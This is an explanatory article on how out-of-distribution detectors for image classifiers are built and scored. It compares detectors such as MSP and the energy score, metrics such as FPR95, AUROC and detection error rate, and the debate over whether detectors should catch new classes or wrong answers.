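# Evaluating out-of-distribution detectors for image classifiers against human expectations

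## How out-of-distribution detectors work and how they are usually scored

An out-of-distribution detector is a safeguard for an image classifier, a network that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes. The detector gives every image a score and withholds the classifier's answer when the score falls below a threshold. Depending on the application, the system may then ask a person, move to a safe state or give no answer. Out-of-distribution images differ in some way from those the classifier was trained on, but which of them a detector should catch is disputed.

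Classifiers need detectors because an ordinary classifier assigns every image to one of the classes it was trained on, even when none fits. Researchers run most tests of detectors on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) gives the example of a photograph of a flying fox, a large bat that is not among those classes. ResNet-50, a widely used network, labelled it "squirrel monkey", but with a low probability, so a simple detector based on that probability would have withheld the label.

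### Logits, softmax and the threshold

A classifier's last layer computes one number per class, the logit, and the class with the highest logit is the answer. The softmax function converts the logits z₁ to z₁₀₀₀ into positive numbers that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₀₀₀)]

Softmax outputs have the form of probabilities, but they don't reliably measure how likely each class is. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, it turns a modest lead for one class into near-certainty. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the top class received an average probability of 91%.

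They found all the same that the top probability tends to be lower on images that the classifier gets wrong, and on images from elsewhere, than on images that it gets right. A detector needs only this relative difference. The score they proposed is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP:

MSP(x) = max(p₁, p₂, …, p₁₀₀₀)

where x is the image. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection", and five years after their work it still rated MSP as a baseline that is "nontrivial to surpass".

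For any score S, the system keeps the classifier's answer if S(x) is at or above a threshold and rejects it otherwise. Developers usually set the threshold so that a high share of images from known classes (those on the classifier's list), by convention 95%, is accepted. They need no unfamiliar images for this, which helps because nobody can collect a representative sample of everything a camera might capture. In the comparison by Bitterwolf and colleagues, the 95% threshold was an MSP of 38%, and the "squirrel monkey" answer scored below it.

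### The energy score and other detectors

Softmax discards some information. Add the same amount to every logit and the probabilities stay exactly as they were, so MSP reflects how far the winning class leads but not how high the logits are overall. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that retains the overall level:

Energy score(x) = log[exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₀₀₀)]

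Strictly, energy is the negative of this quantity, and its sign is flipped for detection so that a higher score means a more familiar image. The logarithm of MSP equals the highest logit minus the energy score. Both terms tend to be large on a familiar image, so the subtraction cancels much of what would have marked the image as familiar.

Invented numbers for a classifier with only three classes make the difference visible:

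| Logits | MSP | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 1 | 0.94 | 5.07 |
| 2, −1, −2 | 0.94 | 2.07 |
| 5, 5, 1 | 0.50 | 5.70 |

The top two rows have the same MSP, but their energy scores differ by three units. Liu and colleagues show a real example from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as bird and truck. A CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number got MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

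In the bottom row, two classes tie. This happens often on ImageNet, which has many classes that look alike. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, pointed out that a classifier then spreads its probability over several of them, so an ordinary picture of a known class gets a low MSP. This is a defect when the aim is to find unfamiliar objects, but a tie can also mean that the classifier has picked the wrong class. The energy score does not reflect that risk here, since the bottom row has the highest energy score in the table. Energy has nonetheless become a standard choice. *TriScore* (2026) attributes energy's advantage over MSP in many large-scale settings to the scale of the logits, which softmax removes.

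Most other well-known detectors also work on a trained classifier without retraining it. Several use its features, the vector of activations in the layer just before the logits. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) caps unusually large activations in that layer, then usually computes the energy score from the resulting logits. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes the Mahalanobis detector, which fits a Gaussian distribution to the training features of each class and scores an image by its distance to the nearest distribution, taking the distributions' shape into account. KNN, from *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022), makes no assumption about shape and uses the distance from the image's normalised features to those of the k-th nearest training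 image. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) measures how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions in which training features vary, and converts this into an extra "virtual" logit. A high softmax probability for that logit signals an unfamiliar image.

The remaining two rely on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. KL-Matching, by Hendrycks and colleagues, computes the divergence between the softmax output and a typical output for each class, and takes the smallest. GradNorm, which Huang, Geng and Li (2021) describe in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, computes the divergence between the softmax output and a uniform distribution, then uses the size of that divergence's gradient with respect to the network's weights as the score. They use this score because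 they found that familiar images produce larger gradients.

### New classes and altered images

An image can be unfamiliar in two ways. In a new-class shift, also called a semantic or label-space shift, it shows something that is not on the classifier's list, like the flying fox, so no available answer is right. In an input shift, also called a covariate or input-space shift, it shows a known class but looks different from the training photographs, for example because it is blurred or is a drawing. A right answer then exists, but the classifier may not give it.

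In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built a test set for each case. Their ImageNet-O holds 2,000 images of new classes to which a ResNet-50 gave confident answers. Some show a Tyrannosaurus rex, which resembles the known class triceratops. For ImageNet-A, they collected photographs of 200 known classes and removed those that ResNet-50 networks could classify. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained. Another automatic filter, meant to keep the errors varied, reduced these to 1,452, and the researchers picked 80 by hand. ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs in total. DenseNet-121, another standard network, classified about 2% of them correctly, compared with an estimated 90% for the graduate students who assembled the set.

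The test sets that recur in studies of ImageNet classifiers are these:

| Test set | Shift | What the images show |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | New class | 10,000 photographs from 110 plant species |
| SUN | New class | Indoor and outdoor scenes |
| Places | New class | 9,822 photographs of 50 kinds of environment |
| Textures | New class | 5,640 images of 47 patterns, such as striped |
| OpenImage-O | New class | 17,632 varied photographs, selected one by one |
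| SSB-hard | New class | 49,000 images from 980 categories of a larger ImageNet |
| NINCO | New class | 5,879 hand-checked images in 64 classes |
| ImageNet-C | Input | Validation images with added noise, blur, weather effects or digital damage |
| ImageNet-R | Input | Art, cartoons, graffiti and sketches of 200 known classes |
| ImageNet-V2 | Input | New photographs, collected to match the original test set |
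| ImageNet-Sketch | Input | Black-and-white drawings of known classes |
| ImageNet-A | Input | 7,500 unaltered but difficult photographs of 200 known classes |

ImageNet-C is the most systematic of the input-shift sets. *RobustART* (2021) describes it as having 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, so every photograph comes in 75 damaged versions. Researchers mostly use sets like this to measure how well the classifier itself performs on shifted inputs, and they usually score detectors on the new-class sets.

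iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures formed the common test for several years. More recently Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a shared benchmark for detectors, settled on five sets and divided them into near and far. SSB-hard and NINCO are near, which is to say hard; iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O are far. With 1,000 varied classes it is difficult to say in the abstract which new class resembles a known one, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the sets by how well existing detectors coped with them.

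Some images in new-class sets show classes the classifier was trained on. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the common sets and, leaving aside the unclear ones, found ImageNet classes in 59.5% of those from Places, 41.6% from SSB-hard, 25.6% from Textures and 2.5% from iNaturalist. Some categories overlap, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Other images include an ImageNet class by accident. The Textures images of stripes include zebras, and a photo of a flying fox also shows oranges. A detector that accepts such an image is marked wrong even when the classifier correctly names the ImageNet object in it. Removing these images lowered the measured error rate of the detectors they tried, in some cases by more than half. To avoid this problem, they built NINCO, a set in which they inspected every image themselves.

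### FPR95 and AUROC

The usual standard is the new-class evaluation, in which a detector should keep every validation image and reject every image of a new class. Validation images are photographs of known classes and were not used in training. A positive is an image that the detector should keep, and a negative is one that it should reject. The true positive rate is the share of positives that the detector keeps, and the false positive rate is the share of negatives that it keeps.

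Both rates rise as the threshold falls, so comparing detectors requires fixing one of them. FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that keeps 95% of the positives, and lower is better. Sun and colleagues tested ReAct with a ResNet-50 and averaged the results over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. With the threshold set to pass 95% of validation images, MSP also passed 67% of new-class images, the energy score 58% and ReAct 31%.

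The other common measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on a single threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes.

FPR95 and AUROC usually agree on which detector is better, but not always. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with Textures as the new-class set, Liu and colleagues report that the energy score has a better FPR95 than MSP (52.79% against 59.28%) but a worse AUROC (85.22% against 88.50%). The measures can disagree because FPR95 describes one point on the ROC curve, whereas AUROC covers the whole curve, including thresholds that nobody would use.

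Readers of the original papers should also check which images count as positive. Yang, Wang and colleagues count known-class images as positive in *OpenOOD*, the first version of the benchmark, whereas Zhang and colleagues count new-class images as positive in version 1.5. The choice doesn't affect AUROC, but it changes FPR95, which in version 1.5 is the share of known-class images that the detector wrongly flags as new at a threshold that catches 95% of new-class images. The scoring has otherwise hardly changed over the years. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still reports FPR95 and AUROC, on the same five ImageNet test sets as version 1.5.

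### How misclassified images affect the score

The threshold for FPR95 is the score that separates the lowest-scoring 5% of validation images from the rest, so the metric depends heavily on which images score lowest. In practice, the classifier gets many validation images wrong, and detectors differ in how they score those images.

For example, suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 validation images correctly, and the detectors are also tested on 100 images of new classes. Detector A gives all 20 misclassified images lower scores than any of the 80 correctly classified ones, while detector B scores both groups alike. For a true positive rate of 95%, each detector must accept 95 validation images. A's threshold must therefore be low enough to accept 15 misclassified images, and it then also accepts 60 new-class images. B can use a higher threshold, which rejects four correctly classified images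 and one misclassified image, and accepts 45 new-class images.

| | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers kept | New-class images kept | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 80 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| Detector B | 76 of 80 | 19 of 20 | 45 of 100 | 45% |

B does better on FPR95, although A's scores separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and B's do not separate them at all. The new-class evaluation counts every image from a known class as one the detector should keep, even if the classifier gets it wrong. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) rejects this rule.

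A detector can also be scored on how well it finds the images that a classifier gets wrong in its own test set. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested MSP on this task and on finding images from a different source. On the first task, MSP reached an AUROC of 97% on handwritten digits, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. On the second, with scene photographs from SUN as the different source, it reached 95% with the CIFAR-10 classifier and 91% with the CIFAR-100 classifier.

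Hendrycks and Gimpel's general description of this second task counts only correctly classified test images as positives, but their image experiments counted all test images, including misclassified ones. Later research split between the two tasks. Some groups continued to study how to find misclassified images. Others studied how to detect images from a different source, which for image classifiers came to mean images of new classes, and kept the name "out-of-distribution detection". They counted every validation image as a positive when scoring their detectors, as Hendrycks and Gimpel had done in their image experiments.

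## The view that a detector should find images of new classes

Defenders of this view hold that a detector should keep every image of a known class, even one that the classifier mislabels. This rule follows from how they define the task. For image classification, Yang and colleagues take the "distribution" in "out-of-distribution" to mean the distribution of labels, so an image is out of distribution when its label does not occur in the training data. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the known labels include airplane, dog and truck, and any class outside the ten, such as apple or mountain, is new. Under this definition, a photograph of a dog shows a known class even if the classifier labels it a cat.

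Zhang and colleagues also give the aim a formula, which they adapted from earlier work on recognising unknown classes. Let f(x) be 1 if the detector keeps image x and 0 if it rejects it. The detector should minimise the open-space risk:

R(f) = N / (N + K), where N = ∫ f(x) p_new(x) dx and K = ∫ f(x) p_known(x) dx

N is the share of new-class images that the detector keeps, and K is the share of known-class images that it keeps. The formula does not include the classifier's answer. A detector could bring the risk to zero by keeping only a few images that clearly belong to known classes, so a second measure is needed to show how many known-class images it rejects. Zhang and colleagues report AUROC and FPR95, which account for both the new-class images kept and the known-class images rejected.

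### An answer key that stays the same

Whether an image shows a new class doesn't depend on the classifier, so the test stays the same when the classifier changes. Zhang and colleagues use, among others, a ResNet-50 with 76% accuracy on ImageNet and a Swin-T, a newer transformer network, with 82%. With either classifier, a detector should keep the same 45,000 known-class images. Under a correctness-based evaluation, a detector should keep exactly the images the classifier labels correctly, which would be about 34,000 for the ResNet-50 and about 37,000 for the Swin-T. A difference in score could then come from the detector or from the change in the test.

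Fixed labels matter most in studies of how a classifier's training affects detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tests 21 detectors on 56 differently trained versions of ResNet-50, using the same eight sets of new-class images throughout. *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Xiong, Xu and Yao, 2025) examines the trained networks that come with torchvision, a popular software library. The later versions are more accurate on known classes but considerably worse at detecting new ones, which contradicts the common assumption that the two abilities improve together. This would have been hard to establish if the labels had changed with the classifier's accuracy.

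Researchers still have to decide which images count as new classes, and any dataset with different labels can supply them. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) called the usual choices "relatively arbitrary" in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, with no guarantee that good scores carry over to the real world. The labels of known-class images are also open to doubt, because *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) is a set of new-class images found in the ImageNet validation set. The boundary between known and new classes is clearest for a classifier with a fixed list of classes. Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, recognise concepts beyond the labels of any one task, so *What Remains OOD?* (2026) questions whether researchers can still draw that boundary in advance.

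### Finding new classes for their own sake

Finding new classes can be useful even when the aim is not to prevent wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues mention remote sensing and the discovery of new fine-grained categories as applications. Suppose that botanists want to extend a classifier for 500 plant species. They need photographs of species that it lacks, which they can label and add to the training data. A blurred daisy that the classifier mistook for another flower doesn't help them, and reviewing each such image takes up an expert's time.

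A system that keeps learning after deployment has to make the same choice. It needs to add a new class if an image shows an unknown species, but train more on daisies if it misclassified a daisy. If the detector rejects both images without distinguishing them, the system still has to work out which kind of image it has.

### OpenOOD and its leaderboard

OpenOOD is the main shared test for this task. Yang and colleagues built the first version because comparisons between papers had become unreliable. Some researchers reported results only on datasets where their method did well, and scores on some older tests already exceeded 99%. The benchmark included 35 methods, some of them from neighbouring fields such as industrial defect detection. For out-of-distribution detection, the known classes came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet or the handwritten digits of MNIST. The "near" sets of new classes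 differed from the known classes only in what the images showed, while the "far" sets also had an obviously different visual style.

In version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues replaced MNIST with ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset that makes experiments cheaper:

| Known classes | Near new classes | Far new classes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN (house numbers), Textures, Places |
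| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places |
| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

Many detectors have settings to tune, and earlier researchers had sometimes tuned them on the test images. Version 1.5 sets aside separate images for tuning. Some methods train on examples of new classes, and in the first version those classes partly overlapped with the ones in the test, which turned detection into ordinary classification. Zhang and colleagues removed the overlap. They also added two "full-spectrum" benchmarks, which include altered images of known classes among the images a detector should keep.

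Their main measure is AUROC, averaged separately over the near and far sets. These are their results, in percent, for detectors applied to a trained ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) or ResNet-50 (ImageNet):

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy score | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
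| KNN | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ViM | 88.7 | 93.5 | 72.1 | 92.7 |
| ReAct | 87.1 | 90.4 | 77.4 | 93.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

ASH, which removes a large portion of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest, ranks first on ImageNet but last on CIFAR-10. KNN is the best of these detectors on near CIFAR-10 classes, but it falls behind MSP on near ImageNet classes. Zhang and colleagues concluded that there was "no single winner". On near ImageNet classes, six years of work after MSP had raised the score by only about two percentage points. Zhang and colleagues reached 82.2% by combining ASH with AugMix, which trains the classifier on extra, artificially varied images.

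The type of network and how it was trained matter as much as the dataset. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that with a Swin-T on the same five ImageNet test sets, ASH has an average AUROC of 45%, which is worse than random guessing, while MSP has 82%. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) compares 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50s and reports that none was best for all training recipes.

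The leaderboard went online with version 1.5 in June 2023. OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) has six rankings, four standard and two full-spectrum, and covers 40 methods. The project has since slowed down. In June 2026, version 1.5 was still the latest release and the last news item was from November 2024, but Yang and colleagues' code supported more than 60 methods and they were still inviting researchers to submit new ones.

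Finding the current best detector requires comparing tables in individual papers. *AdaSCALE* (2025) claims better average results than any earlier method across eight network architectures. In the Swin-T comparison, however, AdaSCALE's average FPR95 is 55%, close to MSP's 58%, while the newer Vendi Novelty Scores reach 39%. *Mining the Shadows* (Denipitiyage, Menon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even the best detectors on OpenOOD wrongly flag about 30% of known-class images.

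### Being unsure and facing something unknown

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, attribute the detectors' still-poor scores to their basic design. Most detectors use either the classifier's features or its logits, and a classifier learns only what it needs to tell the known classes apart. A classifier that has learned to separate cats from dogs may confidently call an airplane a dog because the airplane happens to have the feature it uses to identify dogs.

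Feature-based detectors such as Mahalanobis fail when a new class has features very similar to those of a known one. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and the features of the two overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of 54%, hardly better than guessing.

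To estimate how much error all feature-based detectors would share, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an Oracle, on the features of both known and new classes. A real detector has no examples of the new classes to learn from. They treat the Oracle's remaining error as irreducible. On ImageNet-OOD, a test set of new classes from the larger ImageNet, this error stayed above 5% even for the largest network they tried, which was pre-trained on internet-scale data. This limit applies only to linear separation, and a more flexible classifier might do better with the same features.

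Real detectors do worse than the Oracle, partly because they have no way to select the features that matter. When Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis detector to the feature directions that worked best for detecting a given set of new classes, its AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD reduced performance on Textures and iNaturalist. A developer would have to know the new classes beforehand to choose the right directions.

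Detectors that use logits measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to assign, but a classifier can be very unsure about a familiar image. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several known classes, so more than one label is right. Li and colleagues found that classifiers were much less certain about these photographs, and that logit-based detectors separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

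Detectors can also miss images of new classes. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with the same confidence as for real trucks. Across 14 ImageNet classifiers and three new-class sets, the average FPR95 was 66.5% for MSP and above 60% for the energy score. The chance-level detection reported on the striped images in Textures is weaker evidence than it looks. Some of those images show zebras, a known class, so a confident answer may be correct.

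Li and colleagues then tested common remedies. Combining features with logits, as ViM does, improved detection on Textures but gave no consistent gain on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a collection of new-class images, improved detection on most test sets but not on MNIST, whose digits look nothing like the training outliers. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy on altered images of known classes by over 10%.

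Adding an explicit "other" class had a similar limit. One network was trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly put bottles and cans into that class, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Bayesian methods and ensembles seem better suited, because they estimate how unsure the model is about its own parameters. But that uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate, even though the number of new classes in the world stays the same. In an experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as Li and colleagues added training images. Larger models and more pre-training data improved detection slowly, but it remained far worse than the Oracle's.

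Their last candidate was the generative model, which estimates the probability density p(x) of the training images. A detector instead needs the probability that x comes from elsewhere, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to p(x | new) / p(x). Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with single numbers in place of images. Known examples follow a normal distribution around 0 and new ones a normal distribution around 2, both with variance 1. A model centred on 0 describes the known data perfectly, but it gives −2 and 2 the same density, although 2 is far more likely to be new. Moving the model's centre towards minus infinity makes it useless as a description, but it then ranks smaller numbers as more familiar, which is the ideal order here. The AUROC is about 0.86 for the model centred on 0 and 0.92 for the shifted model.

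All of this is evidence against the detectors, but it doesn't settle whether a detector should find images of new classes. Li and colleagues stress that a dog is easy to tell from a truck, but that a classifier trained only on vehicles has no reason to learn the difference. They want methods that at least try to estimate the probability that an image comes from a different distribution. Part of their evidence depends on accepting that goal. When a detector rejects an ordinary ImageNet photograph because it shows several known objects that could each be the label, they count this as a failure. Someone who wants to catch wrong answers would first ask whether the classifier's answer was wrong.

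### The stated purpose and the measured one

Papers on out-of-distribution detection seldom begin with people who want to find new classes, such as botanists. Yang and colleagues call detection "vital to safety-critical machine learning applications", and Zhang and colleagues also appeal to safety. The main objection to new-class evaluation is that researchers justify their work by the need to prevent wrong answers but then measure whether detectors find new classes.

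*Mining the Shadows* is a recent example. Denipitiyage and colleagues discuss cars that must cope with small animals or debris on the road, and they cite Tesla's chief executive, who in October 2026 described detecting pets at night as the main obstacle to extending the company's robotaxi service in Austin. A grey kitten on grey tarmac is hard to see, but cats may well be a class the system already knows, in which case the danger is that it misses the kitten or misclassifies it. Their experiments, however, test whether detectors can separate CIFAR and ImageNet-200 classes from new ones.

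Two of their illustrations show how much the aims can differ. RankOOD, an earlier method that retrains the classifier, labeled an Afghan hound a Yorkshire terrier and a bee a vase. Its confidence was low both times, so it flagged both images as out of distribution. Denipitiyage and colleagues present these flags as errors because both classes are in ImageNet-200, but the flags would have stopped two wrong labels from reaching the user. Their new method keeps both images and labels them correctly, which is better under either aim. However, it would have scored the same under new-class evaluation if it had kept the bee image and labeled it "vase".

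The definitions allow this confusion. Yang and colleagues want a detector to catch whatever the classifier "cannot or does not want to generalize" to. An image of a bee that the classifier misclassifies as a vase seems to be one it "cannot" generalize to, yet their benchmark requires the detector to accept it.

Defenders of new-class evaluation can reply that finding new classes is a goal in itself, as it is for the botanists, and that misclassified images of known classes are a problem for whoever improves the classifier. This is a good defence of the metric, but it gives up the usual justification, which is that detectors prevent wrong answers. A low FPR95 is then evidence that a detector finds new classes, and anyone who claims that it also prevents wrong answers has to count them separately.

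## The view that a detector should reject the answers a person would call wrong

Zhu and colleagues propose a human-centric evaluation, in which a detector should keep an image if the classifier's answer matches what a person would expect and reject it otherwise. The cause of a wrong answer makes no difference, whether it is a new class, a blurred photograph or an ordinary picture that the classifier gets wrong. They posted the proposal as a preprint in November 2022, and the *International Journal of Computer Vision* published a revised version in 2024.

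Proponents of this view argue that the usual evaluation is flawed given the field's stated purpose of preventing wrong answers, because it credits detectors for accepting misclassified images and leaves out altered images of known classes.

### Misclassified images and altered images

In the hypothetical comparison of detectors A and B, the ranking depended on giving detectors credit for keeping misclassified images. This credit can also change how real detectors rank. When Zhu and colleagues left misclassified images out of the positives and changed nothing else, MSP went from well behind GradNorm on FPR95 to well ahead of it.

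The usual test sets contain no altered images, so a detector's score doesn't reflect how well it handles noise and blur. Adding such images under the old rules is difficult because someone has to decide how much alteration puts an image out of distribution. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the classifier still correctly labels an image with slight random noise, so a detector that rejects the image only discards a correct answer. With stronger noise, the classifier begins to fail on some images but not others.

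Guérin, Delmas and colleagues independently reached the same position in the same month in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), and they measured this problem. Their ResNet-34 labelled 93.7% of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 80.4% when they brightened the images by a factor of two, 55.2% at a factor of three and 37.9% at a factor of four. If "out of distribution" begins at a factor of two, a perfect detector rejects every image at that level, including the four in five that the model labels correctly. If it begins at four, the detector keeps every image at a factor of three, where nearly half the labels are wrong.

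Judging each image by the classifier's answer removes the need to decide how much alteration should get an image rejected. Under this view, a detector should keep a brightened photograph of a cat if the classifier calls it a cat, and reject it if the classifier calls it a plane. Zhu and colleagues call any blanket rule for altered images unreasonable, whether it keeps them all, as in OpenOOD's full-spectrum benchmarks, or rejects them all.

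### A different meaning of "in-distribution"

Yang and colleagues took "distribution" in "out-of-distribution" to mean the distribution of labels. Zhu and colleagues take it to mean the distribution of training images on which the classifier's answer meets human expectations, which they write as P₀. If a classifier, after training, calls one of its own training photographs of a beagle a basset, that photograph is outside P₀, even though the classifier was trained on it many times and beagle is one of its labels.

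P₀ is therefore specific to one classifier, since two networks trained on the same photographs make different mistakes. By design, the proposal lacks the fixed answer key that defenders of new-class evaluation value.

The definition and the scoring rule don't quite match. Under the definition, a detector should reject test images that stray from P₀, which consists of ordinary training images, almost all of them photographs. A pencil sketch of a beagle is very different from those, but if the classifier labels it correctly, the scoring rule requires the detector to keep it. In practice, whether an image should be kept depends only on whether the classifier's answer is correct, and the definition matters only for setting the threshold.

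### How to compute the detection error rate

The evaluation has five steps:

1. Run the classifier on its training images, pick out the ones it labels correctly, and compute the detector's score for each.
2. Set the threshold γ at a low quantile of those scores. For DER95 this is the 5th percentile, so that 95% of the correctly classified training images score higher. For DER99 it is the 1st percentile.
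3. Run the classifier on the test images and compare each answer with the image's human-given label. Images where the two agree are the ones to keep, and the rest are the ones to reject.
4. Let the detector keep the test images that score above γ and reject the others.
5. Count the right answers that the detector rejected and the wrong answers that it kept, and divide by the number of test images.

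The result is the detection error rate, or DER:

DER(γ) = (FN + FP) / (TP + FN + FP + TN)

FN (false negatives) is the number of right answers the detector rejected, and FP (false positives) is the number of wrong answers it kept. TP (true positives) is the number of right answers it kept, and TN (true negatives) is the number of wrong answers it rejected. A DER of 20% means the detector made the wrong decision on one test image in five.

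Zhu and colleagues compute it separately on eight test sets and average the results. Four of the sets contain known classes: the ImageNet validation set, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R. The other four, iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures, are meant to contain only new classes. They don't need the comparison in step 3 because the right label isn't on the classifier's list, so the detector should reject every image. This holds only if the sets contain no images of known classes, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found that some of them do.

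On a new-class set, DER, like FPR95, is the share of images that the detector keeps. The two figures still differ because FPR95 takes its threshold from all validation images and DER95 takes its threshold from correctly classified training images. Zhu and colleagues prefer training images because a detector has to accept or reject each new image by itself, using a threshold fixed in advance from images already known to be good. The "95" therefore applies only to training images. Classifiers tend to give higher confidence scores to images they were trained on, so the detector may keep fewer than 95% of correctly classified test images.

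The text says that only correctly classified images set the threshold, but the printed algorithm loops over all N images of an "in-distribution training dataset" and has no step that discards the misclassified ones. The journal version has the same loop. This discrepancy matters to anyone reproducing the figures. The dataset was probably filtered before the loop begins, since Zhu and colleagues state elsewhere that they treat the correctly classified ImageNet training images as the in-distribution data.

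If a programmer set the threshold using every training image, misclassified images would again lower it, partly bringing back the fault that the proposal is meant to fix. The size of this effect depends on how many training images the classifier gets wrong. The ResNet-34 that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified 127 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, far too few to move a 5% quantile noticeably. ImageNet networks usually misclassify many more.

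The journal version does correct two other errors. The preprint set the thresholds at the 95th and 99th percentiles, which, taken literally, would reject nearly all the good training images. The journal version changes these to the 5th and 1st. In the preprint, one formula also rejected an image scoring exactly γ while others kept it. In the journal version, all of them reject it, as in step 4.

### The two invented detectors under DER

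The two hypothetical detectors from the discussion of FPR95 illustrate what the new rules change. Detector A scored all 20 misclassified images below the 80 correctly classified ones, while detector B didn't separate the two groups, yet B had the better FPR95.

Suppose each threshold is now set to keep 95% of the right answers, which is 76 of 80 (assuming these test images score like the training images). A's threshold must rise until it rejects four right answers. All 20 wrong answers score below that threshold, so A rejects them too. The higher threshold also rejects some of the 60 new-class images that A previously kept, leaving, say, 40. B's threshold doesn't change, because B already kept 76 right answers.

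| | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers kept | New-class images kept | DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 4 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 40 of 100 | 44 of 200 = 22% |
| Detector B | 4 of 80 | 19 of 20 | 45 of 100 | 68 of 200 = 34% |

A now performs better. This result doesn't depend on the assumed figure of 40. At a higher threshold, A can't keep more than the 60 new-class images it kept before, and even if it kept all 60, it would still do better, with a DER of 32%. With 40, A does better on the new-class images alone, without counting the misclassified images. Changing the threshold can therefore reorder detectors even on a test with only new classes.

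### Labels in place of people

The proposed evaluation is called human-centric, but it involves people very little. Zhu and colleagues use the labels that come with each dataset as "alternatives to human expectations". They didn't ask anyone what they expected a classifier to answer, or whether a given answer was acceptable. They claim that people who rely on a classifier are better off if the detector withholds the classifier's wrong answers. This is plausible without a survey, but it leaves open which answers a person would call wrong.

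A label can differ from what a person expects even when the label is not a mistake. ImageNet gives each photograph one label. If a picture shows a desk with a keyboard on it and the label is "desk", the answer "keyboard" counts as wrong, though many people would accept it. In ImageNet-C, the damaged pictures keep the labels of the originals, whether or not anyone could still recognise what they show. Guérin and colleagues ask whether one of their own brightened pictures is still a dog, and they say there is no simple answer.

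This view treats all wrong answers the same. A detector is penalized as much for accepting the label "basset" on a photo of a beagle as for accepting "truck", though a person would surely find the second mistake more alarming.

Another difficulty is that Zhu and colleagues sometimes say a detector should keep the images on which the classifier is reliable, and sometimes those on which it is correct, as if these were the same. Suppose a classifier can't tell two breeds of dog apart and in effect guesses between them, so that half its guesses match the label. To get a DER of zero, a detector would have to keep exactly that half, although the classifier had no better grounds for those guesses than for the others. A person who knew how the classifier reached its answers would probably want all of them withheld. DER can't reflect that preference, because it depends only on whether each answer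 was correct.

### The same rule in safety engineering

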